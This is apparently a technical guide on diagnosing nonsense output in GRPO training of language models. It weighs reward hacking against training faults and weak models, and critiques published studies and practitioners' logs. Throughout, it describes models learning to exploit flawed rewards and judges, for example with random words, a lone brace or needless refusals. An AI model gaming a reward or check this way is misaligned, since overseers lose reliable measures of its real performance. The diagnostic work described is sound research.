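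The average advantage of the degenerate rollouts helps distinguish a flawed reward from a training fault. If it is positive, the trainer is reinforcing nonsense, and the reward is the most likely cause. If it is negative and the nonsense spreads anyway, something is wrong with the update. Suppose three of eight rollouts earn 1, while four failed attempts and a string of stray tags earn 0. The string's advantage is then −0.72, so training should make it rarer. If its share instead grows from 1 to 20 percent over the next 50 steps, the reward can't be the direct cause.

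This check can mislead when a token is rewarded in other rollouts. A stray tag inside correct solutions gets a positive advantage there and may then spread to answers where it earns no reward. Searching the successful rollouts for the same tag can reveal this. Even a few short rewarded strings can have a disproportionate effect, because the original GRPO objective gives their tokens extra weight.

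When the reward stays at zero, Verma recommends checking the spread of rewards within groups, the code that extracts the final answer, and any reward for format. Training dashboards often show the share of groups with equal rewards, but this figure combines groups in which every output failed with groups in which every output succeeded. A developer should count the two kinds separately.

The next test is to run chosen strings through the reward code, including nonsense from the training run, some short openers and symbols, and hand-written good answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its reward formulas, so this test can be done by hand. Its models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Under the simplest reward, a response to a harmless question earns 1.5 points if it isn't a refusal, plus 0.1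 if it has more than five words, minus 0.01 per word. Six random words therefore earn 1.54 points, while a correct answer of 100 words earns 0.60.

The second reward gives fewer points for not refusing, but it also gives as many as 3 points for overlap with a reference answer. Six random words score 0.54 if none matches the reference, while a 100-word answer containing half of the reference's words scores about 1.72. This arithmetic reveals the flaw in the first reward before any training, but it doesn't show that a policy would learn to write random words.

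The good answers on the list need variety too, because a checker that rejects "one half" when it expects "0.5" will make the model look incapable when the reward is at fault. The list should also include some of the model's own real attempts, since the nonsense competes with them in training. A judge can accept a string on one problem and reject it on the next, so each string needs testing on perhaps a hundred problems, and even a clean result rules out reward errors only for the strings on the list.

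### Sampling the starting model

To test whether the model is too weak, a developer samples the starting model with the prompt template, randomness and length limit used in training, then reads a few hundred answers for coherence and measures the success rate with a trusted checker. Using the training reward instead would count any nonsense it rewards as success.

Aphale and Liu calculated a threshold of 8.3 percent for groups of eight, which is a useful reference point for the success rate on each prompt. Small samples can miss rare behaviour. If none of 200 answers is incoherent, the true rate of incoherent answers could still be about 1.5 percent.

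A low success rate makes a capability problem likely but doesn't explain nonsense by itself, because GRPO gets no learning signal from groups in which every rollout fails. A model can also collapse after starting with a high success rate. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that completed 49.1 percent of a set of simple web tasks, such as clicking and typing. In some of their training runs, its success rate fell to zero.

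Their study also suggests an addition to this test that takes little compute: comparing random sampling with always choosing the most probable token. None of 18 GRPO configurations credibly improved the model on tasks it had largely learned, but the same code and reward raised success by up to 22 percentage points on tasks where random sampling succeeded more often than the most probable choice. The gap between the two success rates predicts whether training will help, but not whether the output will stay coherent. The second experiment is still a good control for any failed run, because a completely broken pipeline is unlikely if training with the same code works on another task.

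The best-of-*n* test can use the same samples. For each prompt, a program draws, say, 64 answers from the starting model, scores them with the training reward, and keeps the one with the highest score. The test doesn't update the model, so any nonsense among the winners must come from the starting model and the reward. If the winners are good and clearly better than a random answer, the model can produce good answers and the reward gives them higher scores. In that case, the training procedure is the most likely cause.

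With a reward of 0 or 1, many answers share the top score. If a judge accepts 20 real solutions and one answer that is only a colon, a reader who picks one accepted answer at random will see the colon less than 5 percent of the time. It is better to read every accepted answer, or at least all the unusually short and long ones.

Best-of-*n* also searches much less widely than training. A nonsense string that the model writes once in 100,000 answers has a chance of only about 0.06 percent of appearing among 64. The drift it simulates is small as well. The KL divergence of the best-of-*n* policy from the starting model is at most

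$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.2 nats for 64 samples. A long run with a weak penalty can go much further, and may reach nonsense by a series of steps, each of which makes the next more likely. So a bad result is strong evidence against the reward, while a good result clears it only for mild optimization.

### Comparing the reward with a trusted checker

The best evidence of a reward problem during training is a growing gap between the reward and an independent measure of quality. To check for one, the developer samples answers to a fixed set of new questions at regular intervals and scores them with both. A training fault usually makes both scores fall together, as happened in the runs with mismatched software.

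Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have missed the problem. The independent measure also needs enough questions. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500.

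A checker with the same blind spot as the reward shows no gap. Subtracting the errors present at the start is also important. Lyu and colleagues measured how far each kind of wrong but accepted answer rose above its level at step 0, so that a judge's ordinary mistakes didn't count as exploitation.

Yao and colleagues tried to separate the same causes by comparing each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They used SFT and then GRPO to train versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A much larger model, which wasn't used for the reward in these experiments, judged whether each answer showed reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply.

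With the simplest reward, it put 42.6 percent of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers in that category. This figure alone can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the failures or inherited them. Yao and colleagues therefore calculated a second rate, which covers only the questions where the training reward scored the new answer above the old one:

$$\text{NRFR} = P(\text{new answer is hacking} \mid r_{\text{new}} > r_{\text{old}})$$

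They call this the newly rewarded failure rate. It was higher than the overall rate for both the 2- and 32-billion-parameter models, with either of the two reward formulas above. They conclude that training creates failures.

But the formula doesn't account for whether the old answer was already a failure. Suppose the model gave an irrelevant answer both times, using 30 words before reinforcement learning and 10 words afterwards. The length penalty shrinks by 0.2 points, so the reward rises and the case counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the model had also failed before training. A more direct method would be to take the questions the model answered acceptably before training and count how many it fails afterwards.

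Their other comparison is more convincing. The judge also scored the old and new answers in each pair from 0 to 10. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the average score fell by 0.98 points under the simplest reward and rose by 0.21 under the reward that checks overlap with a reference answer. The training method was the same in both cases, which suggests that the reward caused the difference. The failures were mostly legible refusals and templates rather than nonsense, so the design of the comparison is more useful for diagnosing nonsense than the scores are.

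A second published diagnostic needs no separate judge. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, compare how quickly the reward rises on training problems and on held-out problems. They fit a curve to each reward and convert it into a measure of progress:

$$u(t) = \frac{R(t)-R_0}{R_\infty-R_0}$$

Here $R(t)$ is the reward at step $t$, $R_0$ is its fitted starting value and $R_\infty$ is the level at which it settles. They consider a run healthy if held-out progress keeps pace with training progress, and treat a lag as a sign of reward hacking. They also compute the ratio of the two rates of improvement, and consider a value near 1 healthy.

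The method was tested on GSM8K with three models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using groups of 4 and 16 rollouts and two random seeds. It flagged the two larger models when they were trained with groups of 4. The 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 16 looked healthiest, with a ratio close to 1 through most of training.

The flags are probably false alarms. In the flagged setting, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 25.6 to 40.3 percent on GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K. With groups of 16, it reached only 30.8 percent. If the model had learned tricks specific to its training problems in the flagged setting, it shouldn't have transferred better than it did with groups of 16, where the diagnostic score was better. The progress measure also depends on curves fitted to results on held-out problems, and those fits were poor with groups of 4, partly because the researchers took measurements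 only every 100 steps.

The method also can't detect the most dangerous reward flaws. Both curves use the same kind of reward, so if a judge accepts an opening brace on both training and held-out problems, the curves rise together and the run looks healthy. Dividing by each curve's own range also hides how much the reward improved. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 on training problems but only from 0.2 to 0.3 on held-out ones, the two measures of progress can still match perfectly. The method can detect a failure to generalize, but it can't replace a trusted checker.

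### Changing the prompt format

A model that writes nonsense may still be able to do the task under another prompt. A developer can test this by running both the starting model and the damaged model in the training format and in a new format. The starting model is needed for comparison because the new format may be harder.

Hao and colleagues' collapsed tool-using model passed this test on simple tasks. Such a result rules out a general loss of ability, but it doesn't show whether the reward or the update caused the damage, because a policy can also learn a rewarded trick that appears only under the training prompt.

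Changing the test format can also show that an apparent collapse is a milder problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a model whose score on tasks that need several tool calls at once fell from 69.5 to 0.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The paper traces the drop to the training environment, which always returned a result after each call, so the model learned to make one call and wait. Its syntax was correct, and when it got a second turn, it made the missing call in 95 of the 96 cases that the researchers examined. Its score on tasks with several turns rose from 34 to 58 percent.

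### Testing the training procedure

The easiest test for a numerical fault is to compute the probability of every token in some saved rollouts twice, once with the sampling program and once with the training program, using the same weights. Averages can hide the problem, so the largest ratios between the two probabilities matter, as does whether they grow over the run. A single large ratio is weak evidence. In the stable runs of Ghosh and colleagues, the largest ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it was usually between 2.3 and 2.9.

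If the mismatch grows before the output degenerates, the next step is to repeat the run with matched software or higher precision. If nothing looks wrong, lowering the learning rate is easier. Gan and colleagues show how much this one setting can matter. Their reward checked exactly whether the web task succeeded, and they kept the starting model and the tasks the same:

| Learning rate | Success after training (%) |
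|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.1 |
| 0.000003 | 52.7 |
| 0.00001 | 33.3 |
| 0.00002 | 0 |

Success rates fell by more than the noise at the two higher learning rates, while the small gain at the lowest was within the noise. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it later prevented the complete collapse. Success rates don't measure how much of the output was nonsense, but these results show that training can fail even with a sound reward and a competent starting model.

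Gan and colleagues also tested which weights were responsible for the damage, by restoring one part of the trained network at a time to its values in the starting model. In the model trained at the middle rate, restoring either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers repaired the agent. Restoring the token embeddings didn't, although they accounted for most of the total change in the weights. No single part explained the complete collapse at the highest rate. This method can locate damage without new training, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a flawed reward changes the weights too.

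A lower learning rate can easily lead to a false diagnosis because it slows all learning, including learning a rewarded trick. At a tenth of the rate, a policy that found the trick after 100 steps might need about 1,000. For a fair comparison, the slower run therefore needs to continue until its reward or its distance from the reference model is similar to the original run's. If nonsense then appears while the reward is rising, the lower rate has only delayed a reward problem.

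### Swapping the policy or the reward

The tests that use the most compute repeat the run with one part replaced. One trains a larger policy under the original reward, and another trains the original policy under a trusted reward. Each version needs several random seeds.

If the larger policy succeeds and stays coherent, the smaller model's weakness probably played a part. But the reward could still be flawed, because the larger policy may never have written the string that the reward would have scored highly. Suppose the small model writes an opening brace once in 1,000 answers and the larger one once in a million. Over 300 steps of 256 rollouts, or 76,800 in total, the small model produces about 77 braces. The larger one has only about a 7 percent chance of producing any, so its run would probably look perfect even if the judge accepted every brace.

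Lyu and colleagues had such a run, though with a small model. As a positive control, they trained a policy without planted nonsense against a judge they expected a policy to exploit. In 76,800 samples, the policy wrote only 5 answers of the kinds they were tracking and exploited none of them, even though the judge's flaw was still there.

When a larger model succeeds on hard prompts, its nonsensical answers also get a lower advantage, as the advantage formula implies. With the simplest reward Yao and colleagues used, the share of answers that counted as reward hacking fell from 42.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 percent at 32 billion, although the reward was the same. Testing only the largest model would have understated the effect of the reward's flaw on the 2-billion-parameter model by more than half.

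Model families also differ in how readily they learn to exploit flawed rewards. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to get Qwen 3 models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. In experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried exploits over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A set of exploitable problems can therefore look safe if it is tested on only one family.

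Swapping in a different model changes more than ability. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that GRPO and a close relative quickly reduced the entropy of Qwen3 models but not of Qwen2.5-32B. On one set of tasks, the Qwen2.5 model started with a success rate near 40 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for the Qwen3 models, which wrote very long reasoning. The difference in entropy loss could come from the starting success rate, the length of the answers or something in the earlier training. Using a larger model from the same family removes some of these differences, but not all.

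A better test of the reward is to score the nonsense directly, or to train the larger model on a little of it with SFT and see whether RL then makes it more common.

Replacing the reward is usually more informative. If the original policy stays coherent when trained with a trusted reward on the same prompts and settings, the old reward was necessary for the failure. If the nonsense remains, a training fault becomes more likely, especially when the starting model often succeeds at the task. The new reward should resemble the old one in scale and in how often it rewards outputs, because a much stricter reward can cause other problems.

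*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) tested seven rewards for a model that looks up facts with tools and found that training failed in four different ways. Under two right-or-wrong rewards, the model ended with no correct answers and no validly formatted outputs among 3,531, so an exact check of the answer can be a reliable measure and still be a poor training signal. Another reward, which favoured using different types of tools, brought accuracy to 32.2 percent at step 100. By step 150, search tags were appearing in the model's reasoning, and by step 250 accuracy was close to zero.

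In a mixed case, such as the experiments with planted strings, either swap may stop the nonsense. The developer should then repair the reward first, because a stronger model or easier prompts would leave the flaw in place for a later run.

### The run that filled its limit with random digits

The author of *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* wanted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts in about 20 characters. For an answer of $n$ characters, the reward was

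$$r = -|20-n|$$

The run used groups of eight and a KL weight of 0.001. Before the model had seen 1% of the data, it began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers, and the reward went flat.

Scoring some possible outputs shows what this reward favours. The post describes the nonsense as both 256 characters and 256 tokens long, which is consistent with each token being a single digit. The last row assumes four characters per token.

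| Output | Characters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog ate my homework." | 20 | 0 |
| 20 random digits | 20 | 0 |
| A one-sentence summary | 100 | −80 |
| 256 random digits | 256 | −236 |
| Prose cut off at 256 tokens | about 1,024 | about −1,004 |

The reward is flawed, since 20 random digits earn the highest possible score. But the model wrote 256 digits, which scored worse than any answer of ordinary summary length. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the model was writing before it wrote digits.

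If most of the model's earlier answers were shorter than 256 characters, the collapse lowered the reward. Reward hacking raises the reward, so that label would be wrong, and the most likely cause would be the update or its settings. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues from a mathematical analysis that reinforcement learning has a built-in tendency to produce long answers. This is one possible mechanism, but the paper studies reasoning problems, and nobody has tested whether the tendency explains the digits.

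If the earlier answers were mostly long prose, the digits raised the reward. An answer that never stops always has 256 tokens, so it can only have fewer characters if its tokens are shorter, and no token is shorter than a single digit. In a group with seven pieces of prose cut off at 1,024 characters and one string of 256 digits, the digits get the maximum advantage of +2.47. The label would then fit, although the model had found only a poor way to raise the reward, since a plain sentence of 100 characters would have scored much higher.

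The post's text doesn't state whether the reward went flat above or below its starting level, so the author's label and the claim that the collapsed outputs scored lower than earlier ones are both unproven. The average reward at the first step would settle the question. If it was above −236, the collapse made the score worse. If it was well below, the model improved its score by writing digits.

At the end of the run, all eight rollouts had 256 characters, so their rewards were equal and every advantage was zero. An answer that stopped after 200 digits would have scored −180 and received the full advantage of +2.47. A few such answers could have started a recovery, but the policy evidently almost never produced one.

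The KL divergence rose during the collapse and then settled at about 0.05. The author attributes the fall to the optimizer, which had only the KL penalty left to reduce. The model could still have been writing nonsense at this low value. If 0.05 is an average per token, it adds up to about 13 nats over 256 tokens. After a long string of digits, the reference model also assigns a high probability to another digit, so continuing the string adds little divergence per token.

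The author suggests a bigger model, a better prompt, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty or a judge that penalizes incoherent text. Any of these might work, but making all the changes at once would not identify the cause. It would be more informative to start by sampling the untrained model a few hundred times and recording how long its answers are and how often they hit the token limit. That would show which of the two histories is plausible before anyone trains again.

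### A gibberish collapse without a known cause

The practitioner's log *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* shows that diagnosis can take a lot of work. It describes training an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama to write programs that solve visual puzzles. The model improved at first, which suggests it wasn't simply too weak for the task. After more than 5,000 steps, it began repeating text until it reached the 1,024-token limit, and the reward collapsed.

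The author suspected the reward, which might have scored bad code that ran higher than good code that didn't run, but a simpler reward led to the same collapse. Training without compressing the model's weights didn't help either, and a stronger KL penalty only seemed to delay the overlong answers. A follow-up, *Iteration 35. FP16 vs BF16* (2025), compared two number formats, and both runs collapsed. This makes the format an unlikely cause, but doesn't rule out a mismatch between programs. The author was still unsure whether the sampling program's precision also needed attention.

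The author first noticed the gibberish after adding a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A common version divides a token's raw score, if positive, by the penalty. At the log's setting of 1.05, a score of 20 falls to about 19, which cuts the token's odds against an unused one to about 39 percent of what they were. Program code has to repeat brackets, line breaks and variable names, so the penalty may have pushed the model towards wrong tokens. Sampling the same checkpoint with and without the penalty would test this in minutes. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the model also collapsed without it.

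The falling reward makes a training fault more likely than reward hacking, but the fault can't be identified from the log. Many of the runs also excluded cut-off answers from the update, so an answer that turned into nonsense and ran to the length limit received no direct penalty. The author listed recording the rewards of those answers, and the prompts that led to them, as a next step. This test takes the least effort and would have been worth doing before the long series of new training runs.
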